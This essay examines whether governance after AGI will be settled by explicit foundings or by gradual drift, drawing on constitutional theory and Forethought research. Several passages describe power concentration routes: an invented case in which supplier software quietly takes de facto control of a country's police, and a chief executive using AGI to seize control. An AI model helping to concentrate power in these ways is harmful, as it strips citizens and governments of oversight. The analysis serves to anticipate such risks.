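# Founding moments and gradual drift in governance after AGI

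## The question and the ideas it depends on

Governance after AGI concerns who will hold power, and what rules will bind them, in societies that have artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can do. A society might settle these questions through a founding, an explicit, datable act, such as adopting a charter or treaty, by which its makers intend to set the basic rules. It might also settle them through incremental drift, which consists of many small steps that nobody adopts as a founding. Two invented histories of one country show the difference.

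In one of them, AI systems take over most office work and nearly all research within a few years. The legislature calls an assembly of two hundred delegates, who meet for a month. They argue over who may give orders to the automated police, who owns the income from machine labour, and whether an AI system may hold public office. On the last day they sign a charter of forty articles, which voters approve in the autumn. The date becomes a public holiday.

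In the other history, no assembly meets. The tax office hires an AI supplier to process returns because its bid is the cheapest. Three years later, the interior ministry buys a police dispatch system from the same firm. By default, the software holds any unusual order until the supplier has reviewed it, and nobody at the ministry changes this setting. In the eleventh year, a court rules that officials who follow the system's advice have met their duty of care. Officials who depart from it now risk a lawsuit, so most stop doing so. In the thirtieth year, a newly elected government tries to reverse a policing policy and finds that it can't, because the order is waiting for the supplier's review and the ministry no longer employs anyone who could run the police without the software. The country's written constitution has not changed. Historians date the transfer of power to four different years,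 all of them defensible.

### AGI and the intelligence explosion

Definitions of AGI vary in strictness. *AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman (2023), uses a strict one to study how long institutions could last with AGI's help. It assumes that someone can build an AI system that performs all tasks at least as well, and at least as cheaply, as any particular human. The condition about cost matters for government because a state today relies on officials, soldiers and police officers, any of whom may refuse an order. The state would keep most of them if equally capable machines cost ten times as much, but might replace them if the machines were cheaper.

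An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI speeds up AI research, so that capabilities and technology advance far faster than before. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by the philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, bases its case for expecting one on growth rates. It estimates that human research effort grows by about 4% a year. Each year, better methods let the same hardware run about ten times as many copies of a model of given ability, and the hardware available for running models grows about 2.5 times. Together, these increase the number of copies that can be run about 25-fold a year. If the trends hold until AI contributes as much to research as people do, total research effort would grow at an unprecedented rate from then on, and the paper expects a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years.

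To convey the pace, MacAskill and Moorhouse compress the years from 1925 to 2025 into a decade. The United Nations, the International Monetary Fund, the World Bank, NATO and the forerunner of the European Union all form within eight months. Thirty newly independent states, with written constitutions, appear within a year. John F. Kennedy has twenty minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum over Cuba. People do not speed up, and MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to living through the century at its actual pace while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. The same tenfold speed-up would fit the technical changes in the second invented history into three years, while the courts still heard cases at their usual pace.

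MacAskill and Moorhouse think a speed-up on that scale is likely. In Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, MacAskill put the chance that an intelligence explosion starts within ten years at over one in three. Forethought is the research organisation where he works.

### Constitutions, legal authority and control

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a constitution, in a minimal sense, as a set of norms that create and structure government power and may also limit it. Every state has a constitution in this sense, including Britain, which has no single founding document, and an absolute monarchy, even if its only rule is that the monarch decides. This report uses the word to mean the basic rules, written or not, that settle who holds power in a society and how they may use it. By that definition, the country in the second history may well have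 changed its constitution without changing the document called the constitution, provided its officials had come to treat the supplier's review as binding.

AI developers also use the word "constitution" for a document that describes how a model should behave. The two meanings could converge. In Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), MacAskill and Rose Hadshar point out that the first project to build AGI would have to choose such a document for its systems. They think the most obvious choice is to give the project's governing board the final say wherever the text is unclear or needs changing. If those systems later did most of the work of government, a clause about a project's board would function as a country's basic law.

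Legal authority is the ability to change people's rights and duties, as a legislature does when it enacts a statute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Constitutionalism* traces this idea of legal power to the legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld. De facto control is the ability to decide what actually happens, regardless of who has the legal right to decide. People with legal authority usually also have de facto control, because enough others obey them.

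AGI could separate the legal right to govern from actual control. MacAskill and Hadshar consider a private company that builds AGI. If the AGI answers to the chief executive, they think one-person rule in practice is likely. Even if it answers to the company's governance structure, the chief executive could become a dictator in practice by outwitting the board and the largest shareholders, colluding with them, or ignoring their demands, while the board kept its legal rights. MacAskill and Hadshar rate a private company as the least likely kind of AGI project to end up governing the world, since its home country's government starts with far more force and can step in. Right and control can also separate without a power grab, as in the second history, where the elected government never lost its legal authority over the police.

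In an AGI-enforced institution, AI systems built to uphold the institution's rules interpret and enforce them. MacAskill's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025) applies the idea to national constitutions and international treaties. If the systems worked as their makers intended, whoever held legal authority would also hold actual control for as long as the systems ran.

### Lock-in

Much of the interest in the political settlement after AGI comes from the possibility that it will last for a very long time, which is usually called lock-in. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman say that a feature of society is locked in at a particular time if its long-run outcome is notably uncertain before that time and significantly less uncertain afterwards, with far fewer outcomes still having more than a trivial probability.

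Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman define uncertainty by the forecast of an extremely well-informed observer, not by what people living through the event expect. This observer has watched millions of similar civilisations and treats only effectively unpredictable things, such as the weather, as chance. Suppose that on the day before the delegates sign their charter the observer gives a 50% chance that elected bodies will control the police a thousand years later, and on the day after gives 95%. The signing has locked in that feature. A move from 50% to 55% would hardly qualify, though the definition has no numerical threshold. In the second history the observer's estimate might instead fall by 1.5 points a year, from 50% to 5% over the thirty years. The outcome ends up just as predictable, but no single year accounts for much of the change. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman accept that a group in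 power could make its society slightly more stable each decade and arrive at highly stable values without any sharp point at which lock-in happened.

The philosopher Toby Ord gives a rival definition in *The Precipice* (2020), in which key aspects of civilisation's future become almost impossible to change. It is hard to say for whom change is impossible. Rulers might be free to remake their society at any time and yet never do so, and MacAskill regards such cases as central examples of lock-in. A definition in terms of uncertainty covers these cases, as well as events after which a great deal still changes. MacAskill's example is whether the United States or China becomes dominant after the creation of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Which country becomes dominant could narrow the range of long-run outcomes even if the system of government later changed dramatically.

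Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman acknowledge that their definition is too broad to distinguish a rash decision to fix one person's current opinions forever from the settled view of a society that has reflected at length and would still listen to a new argument. Calling something locked in therefore does not imply that it is good or bad. Human extinction counts as a lock-in event, and a lasting guarantee of basic rights might too.

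### Hinges of history

The philosopher Derek Parfit wrote in 2011 that "We live during the hinge of history", but did not define the phrase. MacAskill (2020), in *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, defined it in terms of a time's influentialness, which is how much expected good someone can do by spending a unit of resources directly at that time rather than investing it. Strictly, the hinge of history is the most influential time of all. More loosely, a hinge is any time at which resources aimed at the long-term future have unusually great influence. An earlier post by MacAskill, *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, compares two altruists who care about the long-term future and live at different times. The more influential time is that of the altruist to whom you would rather give an extra unit of resources that must be spent on direct work. MacAskill excludes investment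 because earlier generations could otherwise nearly always have more influence by saving for later ones. At 5% a year, money grows about 17,000-fold in two centuries.

Influence in this sense depends on what people can know. MacAskill imagines a hunter-gatherer who could have shaped the entire human future but had no way of knowing it. In MacAskill's terms, that time was pivotal but not especially influential. The distinction matters for drift because the official at the interior ministry who left the default setting alone may have had the chance to shape the future of the country's police, when nobody could have known it.

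Leverage here means how much a given amount of effort changes the long-run future. A decisive moment is a short period in which people have far more leverage than at other times. It can pass without anyone noticing. Lock-in can also occur without a decisive moment. For example, an asteroid that nobody could deflect would remove the uncertainty about humanity's survival without giving anyone leverage.

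Whether the present is a hinge is disputed. MacAskill argued in 2020 that it probably is not the most influential time ever. Mogensen (2022), in *The Hinge of History Hypothesis*, found the definition ambiguous and criticised the arguments. By 2025 MacAskill was telling 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that progress in AI had made the next five to ten years look special after all. Another hinge might still come after AGI arrives, when societies make their political settlement.

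One reason to expect this is that the arrival of AGI leaves the rules of governance undecided. It changes what machines can do and who has the best ones, but some of the most durable arrangements, such as AGI-enforced institutions, become possible only afterwards. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think that AI with the right stabilising characteristics could take longer still to develop. Governments might also postpone settling the rules on purpose. MacAskill and Hadshar favour running a multinational AGI project under an explicitly interim arrangement, with a binding agreement to renegotiate after a set number of years, as the member countries of the satellite organisation Intelsat once did. They reason that people will design a better permanent system after more thought and with AI to help them.

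Politics may have the same effect. In *The Most Dangerous Time in AI Policy*, Anton Leicht argues that the lasting choices will be made between AGI and superintelligence, because policy for superintelligence will become a practical subject of debate only once human-level systems are widely used. Part of the debate is about when philanthropists should spend their money. In Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, MacAskill and Tom Davidson discuss the case for spending most philanthropic funds during the intelligence explosion. Manifund's reply, *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, urges large donors to give much more of their money before 2030.

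There is serious reason to doubt that the later settlement would be the decisive moment. MacAskill and Moorhouse themselves hold that agreements to share power after AGI are feasible only if people work on them before the intelligence explosion. MacAskill also describes a process called lock-in escape velocity, in which leaders who are secure for ten years use that time to secure another twenty, and then another forty. If that happens, the contest for the first ten years would be the decisive one, and a later settlement would ratify its result.

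### Three questions

Whether a founding or incremental drift is more likely is a forecasting question. The answer depends on such things as how fast AI advances, whether governments see any reason to call an assembly, and how much they have already signed away by contract. Which path would be better depends on values as well as facts. A month of open argument might give a charter a legitimacy that no procurement contract has, but the charter might also preserve opinions people held during a single year when they were frightened. A third question is whether either path contains a decisive moment, which depends on how much the long-run future would have differed if people had acted otherwise during some short period.

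Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. A reformer can think a founding would be much better than drift but still expect drift, which is a good reason to campaign for an assembly. A sceptic can expect a charter but think it will change nothing, because the people who run the machines will already have de facto control when the delegates arrive. Having a date does not make an event decisive. The signing that the first country celebrates every year may have been one of the less important events of its decade, and the purchase of the dispatch software may have mattered more than anything else in the second history.

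How much a founding matters may depend on what happens centuries later. MacAskill thinks the American founders may turn out to have shaped the very long-run future by writing liberal values into a constitution that has preserved them, in modified form, for more than two hundred years. For that to happen, the United States would have to win the race to superintelligence, and the resulting order would have to include AGI-enforced institutions based on those values.

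## What counts as a founding

The American Constitution is the founding most people think of first, and it has every feature they tend to associate with one. It has a text and a date, and delegates from twelve states drafted it. It covers the whole of national government and is very hard to amend. It also changed whom people obeyed. Seven years after the signing, President Washington sent militia against Pennsylvania farmers who refused to pay a federal whiskey tax.

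Few other cases have all six features, and a settlement after AGI might have any mixture of them. Only the date is part of the definition of a founding, so a charter can be a founding even if a bare majority can repeal it the next year or nobody obeys it. The other five affect how much the founding matters.

### Features that come apart

For something to count as a founding, a historian must be able to say when its makers adopted the rules, but the work may take years. The US founding could be dated to September 1787, when the delegates signed the Constitution, to June 1788, when the ninth state ratified it, or to March 1789, when the new Congress first met. Richard Albert and Kevin Frazier, who have written on whether AI should help to draft constitutions, describe constitution-making as a series of steps that call for varying amounts of public participation.

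Founders' authority is often doubtful at the start. The Philadelphia delegates ignored both the Articles of Confederation, which were then in force, and their own states' instructions, as the law professor Suzanna Sherry recounts in *The Ghost of Liberalism Past* (1992). They gained their authority afterwards, when the states ratified the text and people came to treat it as law. Some critics of AI companies think these companies have the power to make rules today but no such authority. Stanger (2026), in *The AI stack’s architecture is a constitution. It’s being written without us*, argues that a small number of private firms are in effect writing a new constitution for American life without input from citizens. The public might come to accept those rules too, but software suppliers, unlike the delegates, can set defaults without asking anyone to ratify them.

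A text can also pass every formal test and leave power roughly where it was. The amendments that followed the American Civil War promised Black citizens equal civil rights and the vote, and they were strongly protected against change, but they had little effect for most of a century. The legal scholar John McGinnis argues in Law & Liberty's *Civil Rights and Constitutional Moments* that the amendments were adequate as written, and that the main problem after Reconstruction was that nobody enforced them according to their original meaning. The Voting Rights Act of 1965 did much more to change who could actually vote in the South, even though it is an ordinary statute that Congress can amend, and the Supreme Court struck down a central part of it in 2013.

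### Explicit or tacit, sudden or slow

A change in the basic rules can be explicit or tacit, and either kind can be sudden or slow, although people often assume that explicit changes must be sudden and tacit ones slow. A change is explicit if the people making it present it, at the time, as a change in the basic rules, and tacit if they don't. Whether it is sudden or slow depends on how long the new arrangement takes to replace the old one.

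| | Sudden | Slow |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit | The UN Charter, which governments signed and brought into force within 1945 | The European treaties, a series of signed agreements that built a union over decades |
| Tacit | An AGI project that becomes a government in practice because a country comes to depend on its systems | British cabinet government, which grew out of customary rules over generations |

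Governments openly negotiated and signed each of the European treaties, but no single treaty created the union that exists now, so it had no single founding. If a company with an AGI project came to run a country's defence and administration within a few months, the change would be neither a founding nor gradual drift. A forecaster who is confident that nobody will call an assembly after AGI therefore can't conclude that governance will be decided by gradual drift, because de facto control could also shift suddenly and tacitly.

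An intelligence explosion would make the columns harder to apply. An assembly that deliberated for three years would be quick by the standards of past constitutional assemblies but slow compared with the machines it was writing rules for.

### Ackerman's constitutional moments

The American legal scholar Bruce Ackerman has argued since the late 1980s that a country can remake its constitution without formally amending it. His *We the People* (1991) distinguishes decisions by the American people from decisions by their government. In ordinary politics, citizens pay little more attention than they need to vote, so the winners of an election can't claim to speak for the people as a whole. In higher lawmaking, a large part of the public spends several years thinking seriously about the country's direction, and politicians who carry out its choice speak for the people.

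To make higher law, a political movement must persuade an extraordinary number of citizens to take its proposal more seriously than they usually take politics. It must also give its opponents a fair chance to organise, and then keep majority support while both sides repeatedly debate the proposal's merits. Afterwards, most people return to their private lives, and the Supreme Court must protect what they decided from ordinary politicians until the people take up higher lawmaking again.

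In 1992 Sherry divided the process into four stages: signalling, proposing, deliberating and codifying. The New Deal shows how they are supposed to work. Franklin Roosevelt's election in 1932 signalled that a new constitutional programme was on the agenda. His administration's early laws were the proposals, and the Supreme Court struck down several of them. The conflict between president and Court gave the public something to deliberate about, and Roosevelt won the 1936 election by a landslide. From 1937 the Court, which he gradually filled with his own appointees, codified the result in a run of decisions, without a constitutional amendment. The decisions abandoned the idea that the national government had only limited powers over economic and social development.

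Ackerman at first counted three successful episodes: the original founding, Reconstruction and the New Deal. He later added the civil rights era, the subject of one of the three lectures in *The Living Constitution* (2007), though he came to see it as a smaller change within the existing order. The later version of his model has five stages, which *This Is Not a Constitutional Moment* (2026), a post on the American politics blog emptywheel, matches to events of that era. The signal was *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 decision against segregated schools. Marches and organising were the proposal, the Civil Rights Act of 1964 was the trigger, and Lyndon Johnson's landslide that autumn ratified the change. The Voting Rights Act and Richard Nixon's continued enforcement consolidated it.

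### Seeing a moment before it is over

It is much easier to match events to these stages once you know the outcome. Sherry illustrated this objection with Ronald Reagan. In Ackerman's account, Reagan's attempt to change the constitutional order failed when the Senate rejected his Supreme Court nominee Robert Bork. Sherry pointed out that the Senate then confirmed Anthony Kennedy, whom she considered equally conservative, and that two more conservative justices soon followed. If nobody can identify a constitutional moment until its results have lasted, she argued, the theory is just "winner's history". In the meantime, a judge who carries out a president's programme can't know whether he is obeying the people or usurping their power.

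Jack Balkin, another constitutional scholar, points out in *Bruce 3.0* (2014), a post on his law blog Balkinization, that nobody in the 1930s or 1960s could have thought of themselves as passing through five stages that Ackerman had not yet described. Roosevelt told the public that he was going back to the framers' Constitution, and Balkin could find no official in the civil rights era who publicly announced that the country was amending it. Ackerman could require only that people knew fundamental issues were at stake, but then the fight over Obamacare would seem to qualify too. Keith Whittington, in *From Democratic Dualism to Political Realism*, thinks Ackerman undermines his own theory by defending the New Deal, because that defence seems to make the Constitution whatever powerful officials declare it to be.

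Ackerman answered on the same blog later that month, in *A Third Founding* (2014). He thinks voters knew what they were deciding because Roosevelt's opponents told them. Alf Landon, the Republican candidate in 1936, made Roosevelt's constitutional radicalism a central issue in his campaign and lost. In 1940 Wendell Willkie promised to stop appointing New Deal justices and return to the old principles, and he lost too. Ackerman says this is hard to appreciate because lawyers now regard the old Court's decisions as simple mistakes. At the time they were a plausible reading of the inherited Constitution, so rejecting them was a real choice.

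Ackerman also denies that formal amendment guarantees public understanding. McGinnis had argued that people know they are making higher law when they use Article V, the Constitution's amendment procedure, because they learn about it at school. Ackerman replies that surveys find few Americans who know the basic rules of their government, and he offers the Twenty-fourth Amendment as an example. Ratified in 1964, it banned poll taxes only in federal elections. Its leading sponsor was a segregationist senator, and the NAACP opposed it in Congress, fearing that if such a modest measure needed an amendment, stronger ones would too, and Southern states could block those. The amendment never attracted much public attention, whereas 70 million television viewers watched Johnson propose the Voting Rights Act a year later.

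Ackerman has much the stronger argument on public attention. A society could adopt a formal charter for AGI that hardly anyone had read, and fight over an ordinary statute that everyone understood. He is less convincing on how to recognise a moment before it ends, because he identifies failed moments by their defeats. Even hindsight may not be enough, since in 2014 he and Balkin still disagreed about the same thirty years of evidence. Balkin believes that a new constitutional regime began in the 1980s, while Ackerman believes that every attempt since then has failed. The question is no easier for people living through events. The emptywheel post of January 2026 disputes a claim by Donald Trump's supporters that the United States is going through a constitutional moment.

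This is a serious defect in a theory for judges, who have to know which past decisions bind them, but it matters less to historians, who can wait. People living through a settlement after AGI would be closer to the judges, because they would want to know whether their rules were provisional or permanent. If the settlement were made by an explicit act with a text and a date, they could at least learn what its makers intended.

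### AI as a constitutional moment

The phrase "constitutional moment" is now used well beyond American law. In 2025 a writer who posts as atb on the EA Forum, a discussion site for people interested in effective altruism, began a sequence called *AI as a Constitutional Moment*. The opening post starts with a parable in which ten million alien refugees crash on Earth in 2025 and cannot leave. They are enough like humans that the two groups could live together, but they have different needs, values and abilities. Humans and aliens have to renegotiate the basic structures of society so that both can flourish.

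In atb's view, AI puts real societies in a similar position, partly because it will change them radically. It will affect work, medicine, education and war. AI systems will eventually pursue complicated goals on their own over long periods, and the law will have to treat them as a new class of agent. If some of them turn out to be conscious, people will have to decide whether they can vote and whether anyone may create them to serve.

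The changes may also be rapid. When factories moved from steam to electricity, companies had to build new plants, but the physical infrastructure of AI is mostly confined to data centres. Individuals can adopt AI without waiting for their institutions, as students and teachers already have. An intelligence explosion could speed up the changes further.

The last reason is the loss of distributed power. Rulers today need people to carry out their orders, and they depend on people's labour for wealth and military strength. AI could reduce both kinds of dependence and concentrate power in whoever controls it.

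The parable suits the argument about radical change better than the argument about power. The aliens arrive on a single day, as a group that could send negotiators, whereas AI systems arrive one version at a time and have owners. The parable would be a better guide to who might end up in charge if three companies owned all the aliens.

All three reasons show that societies may need new basic rules, but not that anyone will sit down to write them, and atb doesn't claim this. The sequence allows that a constitutional moment may be implicit, with many people shaping the outcome and no document at the end. It may also go unrecognised, as perhaps happened when people first settled in one place and faced new questions about communal life. It may last for years, decades or even centuries. With AI, according to atb, the renegotiation will probably take at least years or decades, and atb argues that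 the urgent task is to protect people's ability to go on deliberating.

This concession gives up most of what the word "moment" normally conveys. Ackerman wanted his moments finished within about a decade because, as Balkin explains, much longer ones no longer reflect one public's deliberation and start to look like the slow shifts of ordinary politics. The civil rights era already strains this limit, because it ran from 1954 to 1974 and the public changed a good deal in between. A moment that can last a century without anyone noticing has no such limit. Only a difference of pace remains, since atb describes a moment as a rise above the usual background level of renegotiation. But drift can speed up too, so the thirty years in which the invented interior ministry lost control of its police might well count as a constitutional moment, although they contained only drift.

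Elsewhere in the sequence, atb describes renegotiation as people reflecting and arguing together about how to live, which gives a better way to tell a constitutional moment from drift. People can renegotiate without thinking of themselves as founders. The first villagers presumably quarrelled about who owned the stored grain. A constitutional moment can therefore differ from drift even when it is slow and nobody names it, provided that people contest the basic rules while the outcome is still open. The ministry's software does not meet this condition, because nobody argued about the default setting until it was too late to change it. Speed may even help, because, as atb observes, people can get used to a harm that grows day by day but may act against one that arrives all at once.

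### The UN Charter

The UN Charter is the closest thing the world has to a founding document, and it fits most of the six features well. The text has 111 articles. Delegates from fifty countries began negotiating in San Francisco on 25 April 1945 and signed it on 26 June, and it took effect on 24 October, now celebrated as United Nations Day. Its scope is very wide for a treaty. It deals with war, the settlement of disputes, economic cooperation and the administration of some colonies, and it puts members' duties under the Charter above those under any other treaty. An amendment needs the approval of two-thirds of the members, including all five permanent members of the Security Council, so any one of the five can block a change.

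The drafters' authority is harder to assess, because much of the text came from one government. US State Department officials had spent years planning a postwar organisation, and their draft was the starting point for talks with Britain, the Soviet Union and China at Dumbarton Oaks in Washington in 1944. The US also proposed the voting formula that gives each permanent member a veto, and Churchill and Stalin accepted it at Yalta in February 1945. At San Francisco the smaller countries won a broader role for the General Assembly, but they could not remove the veto. Tom Connally, a senator in the American delegation, tore up a copy of the draft in front of them to show what voting it down would mean. The preamble is written in the name of "the peoples of the United Nations", though only four African countries took part and India signed while still under British rule.

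The UN Charter did the least to change who is obeyed. It created a new legal duty for members to carry out the Security Council's decisions. But any permanent member can veto a substantive decision, so the strongest states accepted no superior. Under the Charter, members were also supposed to make armed forces available to the Council through special agreements, but no country has ever concluded one. Soldiers and police continued to take orders from their own governments.

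Most of this was deliberate. Twenty-five years earlier, the Senate had kept the United States out of the League of Nations, partly because senators feared the League could commit American troops to war. The State Department's planners wanted a charter that the Senate would ratify and Stalin would sign. The Senate approved it in July 1945 by 89 votes to 2.

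## How a constitution changes without a founding

The UN Charter was an explicit founding that left most power with those who already held it. The British House of Lords, by contrast, changed in both membership and powers without any assembly meeting to redesign it. In 1900 its members were hereditary aristocrats and bishops, who could reject any bill. A century later most of its members were appointees, and the chamber could delay most bills but not stop them.

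*A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change* (2010), by the political scientists James Mahoney and Kathleen Thelen, begins with the British House of Lords. Mahoney and Thelen recount that the early Labour Party wanted to abolish the chamber, which shut out nearly everyone the party represented, but passed up repeated chances to do so. A Liberal government cut back the Lords' powers in 1911. A Conservative government added life peers, who cannot pass on their seats, in 1958, and a Labour government removed most of the hereditary peers in 1999. Parliament made each change openly, by statute, but never presented any of them as a founding. In the preamble to the 1911 Act, it said it intended to replace the Lords with a chamber "constituted on a popular instead of hereditary basis", but it has still not done so.

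### Four kinds of gradual change

Mahoney and Thelen sort gradual change into four kinds, according to what happens to the old rule. They follow earlier work by Thelen and the sociologist Wolfgang Streeck.

In displacement, a new rule replaces the old one. This can happen suddenly in a revolution, but it is slow when new institutions compete with old ones for followers. Mahoney and Thelen give the example of China and Cuba, where state control of the economy stays in place while more and more people do business through markets, which may eventually overtake state control.

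In layering, people add new rules to an old one that stays in force. A school district might keep its neighbourhood schools but introduce vouchers that parents can spend elsewhere. The vouchers gradually reduce the enrolment and funding those schools depend on. The life peerages of 1958 were also layering, since no hereditary peer lost his seat that year.

Drift, in the narrow sense, occurs when a rule stays the same but changed circumstances alter its effect. After the Second World War, millions of Japanese moved from the countryside to the cities. The governing Liberal Democratic Party, which was strongest in rural districts, neglected to reallocate parliamentary seats to match. Although no one in Tokyo had lost the right to vote, by the 1972 election a vote in the most favoured district carried nearly five times the weight of a vote in the least favoured.

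In conversion, the wording also stays the same, but people put the rule to a new use. The US Constitution gives Congress power to regulate commerce "among the several States". In the 1930s this clause became the legal basis for national labour law, in decisions that Ackerman counts as part of a constitutional moment. In the 1960s it supported a ban on racial discrimination in hotels and restaurants. From the 1990s a more conservative Supreme Court used the same clause to limit Congress's power.

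A single transfer of power can combine several kinds of gradual change. In the invented country whose interior ministry lost control of its police, the supplier's contract added a review step to the existing chain of command, which is layering. The court that protected officials who followed the software's advice put an old duty of care to a new use, which is conversion. The minister's legal power to command the police never changed, but it had less and less effect as the ministry lost the staff who could act on it, which is narrow drift.

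### Vetoes and room for interpretation

Mahoney and Thelen think two conditions largely determine which kind of change occurs. One is how easily the old rule's defenders can block change, which they can do when a few of them are very powerful or when a proposal has to pass many stages. The other is how much discretion the rule leaves to the people who interpret and enforce it.

| | Little room for interpretation | Much room for interpretation |
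|---|---|---|
| Strong veto | Layering: European conservatives could not dismantle public pensions, so they added voluntary private ones | Narrow drift: a US administration leaves workplace safety law in force but enforces it weakly |
| Weak veto | Displacement: market trade overtakes a planned economy | Conversion: French employers took laws of 1981 that were supposed to strengthen unions and used them to set up rivals to the unions |

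A strong veto protects a rule from repeal but does not ensure that anyone keeps it up to date. Defenders who can block a bill may be unable to pass one that makes the updates they need. Mahoney and Thelen observe that many monarchies declined in this way, as kings failed to defend their old position while parliaments developed around them.

A charter that is very hard to amend may do little to keep the order it creates from changing. The difficulty makes repeal less likely, but it gives people who would have repealed the charter good reason to add rules alongside it or let it go out of date.

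Room for interpretation can also strengthen a weak rule. Congress nearly refused to create the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission in 1964, and deliberately gave it few powers. The commission's staff then worked with civil rights groups to bring cases to court, and judges read the law broadly. They built one of the strongest affirmative action systems in the world within the limits of that statute.

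Gradual change can be hard to see from outside. *Gradual institutional change*, a blog post about the book containing Mahoney and Thelen's chapter, discusses Dan Slater's study of Indonesia under Suharto, who ruled from 1966 to 1998. Power passed from a group of officers to Suharto himself, who came to rely on civilian organisations almost as much as on the army, yet the regime looked like stable military rule throughout. In Brazil, reformers spent years building universal health care inside the dictatorship's local health services, although it seemed to arrive with democracy in the 1980s.

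### Rules that no court enforces

Much of Britain's constitution rests on practice. The Victorian lawyer A. V. Dicey divided its rules into laws, which courts enforce, and practices that officials treat as binding even though courts don't enforce them. Lawyers call these practices constitutional conventions, but this report calls them customary rules because a constitutional convention can also be an assembly that drafts a constitution. By customary rule, the monarch approves every bill that both Houses of Parliament pass, and ministers resign when they lose the support of the House of Commons.

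Customary rules can be as strong as laws. In Dicey's time, a government that went more than a year without summoning Parliament would soon have been in conflict with the courts, because the statute authorising army discipline needed renewing every year. Other customary rules had no such legal support, so ministers who persuaded the Commons to pass a bill after one reading instead of the usual number risked only unpopularity.

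Countries with written constitutions have customary rules too. The American framers expected presidential electors to use their own judgement. By the time Dicey was writing, an elector who did so would have disgraced himself, although no amendment had taken that freedom away. Another customary rule limited presidents to two terms, until Franklin Roosevelt won a third in 1940. In 1951 the states ratified an amendment that made the limit law.

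*Constitutional Norm Entrepreneuring* (Tamir 2021) lists this sort of formalisation among the ways to defend a threatened rule. It uses Mahoney and Thelen's four kinds of change to describe how customary rules change, and adds a fifth, exhaustion, for rules that break down.

### What officials treat as law

British courts treat whatever the monarch and Parliament enact as law. This rule fits neither half of Dicey's division. Courts use it every day, so it is more than a political custom. But a statute can't be the source of its authority, because judges would already have to accept the rule to treat that statute as law.

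The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart used the term "rule of recognition" for the shared official practice that fixes what counts as law in a society ("The Foundations of a Legal System", in *The Concept of Law*, 1961). Hart finds this rule by following a chain of authority. A by-law of Oxfordshire County Council is valid because a minister's order authorised it, the order is valid because a statute gave the minister the power to make it, and the statute is valid because Parliament enacted it. The chain ends at the rule that what Parliament enacts is law. Asking whether that rule is itself valid is like asking whether the metre bar in Paris, then the standard for all metres, is really a metre long. The only factual question left is whether officials use the rule, which one answers by watching what they do.

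Hart thought a legal system exists only if people generally obey its laws and officials accept the rule of recognition as a common standard, which includes criticising colleagues who depart from it. Ordinary citizens need not understand or approve of the rule. He admitted that a society in which only officials accepted it might be "deplorably sheeplike", and that the sheep might end up in the slaughterhouse, but it would still have a legal system.

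Because the rule of recognition consists of practice, it can change while every text stays the same. In Hart's example, the British Parliament creates a colonial legislature by statute and keeps the power to override it. Eventually, the same legislature may sit under the same statute, but local judges no longer accept that Parliament can make law for them. The legislature's acts are now law because local officials treat them as law. This shift took decades in some countries, including Australia. English courts might continue to hold that Parliament could legislate for the territory, which would be correct in English law even though officials in the territory no longer accepted it.

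The philosopher Peter Suber argues in *Hart's Theory of Acceptance* that if acceptance and usage can make something law, they can also establish a new rule about how the law may change. A constitution's amending clause is then only one way to amend it.

Hart's account is less clear about what happens when officials disagree. In South Africa in the 1950s, the legislature and the courts disagreed over which laws the legislature had power to pass. The legislature created a special court to overrule the ordinary judges, and the judges declared the special court invalid. The government gave up this approach. Hart thought that if it had continued, the country would have alternated endlessly between two views of what was law, while most legal business carried on as usual.

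Changing a practice shared by thousands of officials normally takes a long time, because many of them have to go along with it. A society that used a few AI systems to identify and apply the law would lose that protection. Whoever controlled the systems could change the practice in every office with one update, without amending a statute.

### Two written orders that changed in practice

The UN Charter is a good test of whether practice can override a text, because the text is plain. Article 27 requires the "concurring votes of the permanent members" for any non-procedural Security Council decision, and the French version refers to the votes of all the permanent members. An abstention is not a concurring vote, so on a literal reading every abstention by a permanent member is a veto.

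The Council abandoned that reading almost immediately. In April 1946 the Soviet Union abstained on a resolution about Franco's Spain because a vote against would have blocked it. Its delegate, Andrei Gromyko, insisted that he was setting no precedent. Other permanent members abstained in later votes, and the Council kept treating the resolutions as adopted. An amendment that took effect in 1965 enlarged the Council and raised the number of votes needed under Article 27 from seven to nine. The governments that agreed to it could also have corrected the phrase about concurring votes, but did not.

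South Africa told the International Court of Justice that a Security Council resolution on Namibia was invalid because two permanent members had abstained. The court rejected this argument in 1971 because UN members had generally accepted that a permanent member's abstention does not block a resolution. The Council has since relied on this practice to authorise force against Iraq in 1990, when China abstained, and in Libya in 2011, when China and Russia both abstained.

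Hart doubted that international law as a whole has a rule of recognition. But UN members do share a practice for identifying valid Security Council resolutions, and part of that practice changed without any change to the wording of the UN Charter.

In Europe, judges led the change. The treaty that six countries signed in 1957 to create the European Economic Community did not say whether citizens could rely on it in national courts, or whether it overrode national statutes. Van Gend en Loos, a Dutch transport company, went to court because the Netherlands had raised the duty on a chemical the company was importing from West Germany. Three of the six governments, including the Dutch, argued that private parties could not enforce the treaty. In 1963 the European Court of Justice held that they could. A year later the court considered the case of Flaminio Costa, a Milan lawyer who had refused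 to pay his electricity bill in protest at the nationalisation of the industry. It held that European law prevails over national statutes, including later ones.

The European judges could not create this order alone, because national judges had to accept it too. France's highest administrative court did not do so until 1989. Germany's constitutional court still claims the right to reject European measures that go beyond the powers Germany has transferred, and in 2020 it invoked that right against the European Central Bank's bond purchases. As in Hart's South African example, officials can disagree about the ultimate source of law while ordinary cases proceed normally.

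European governments later tried to write the same order into a constitution. The treaty they signed in 2004 would have stated outright that European law has primacy. French and Dutch voters rejected it in 2005, but much of its content returned in the Lisbon Treaty, which came into force in 2009 without the word "constitution" in its title. Governments replaced the primacy clause with a declaration recalling what the Court had already decided. Primacy therefore continued in practice after the treaty was rejected, though voters had never been asked to approve it as a practice.

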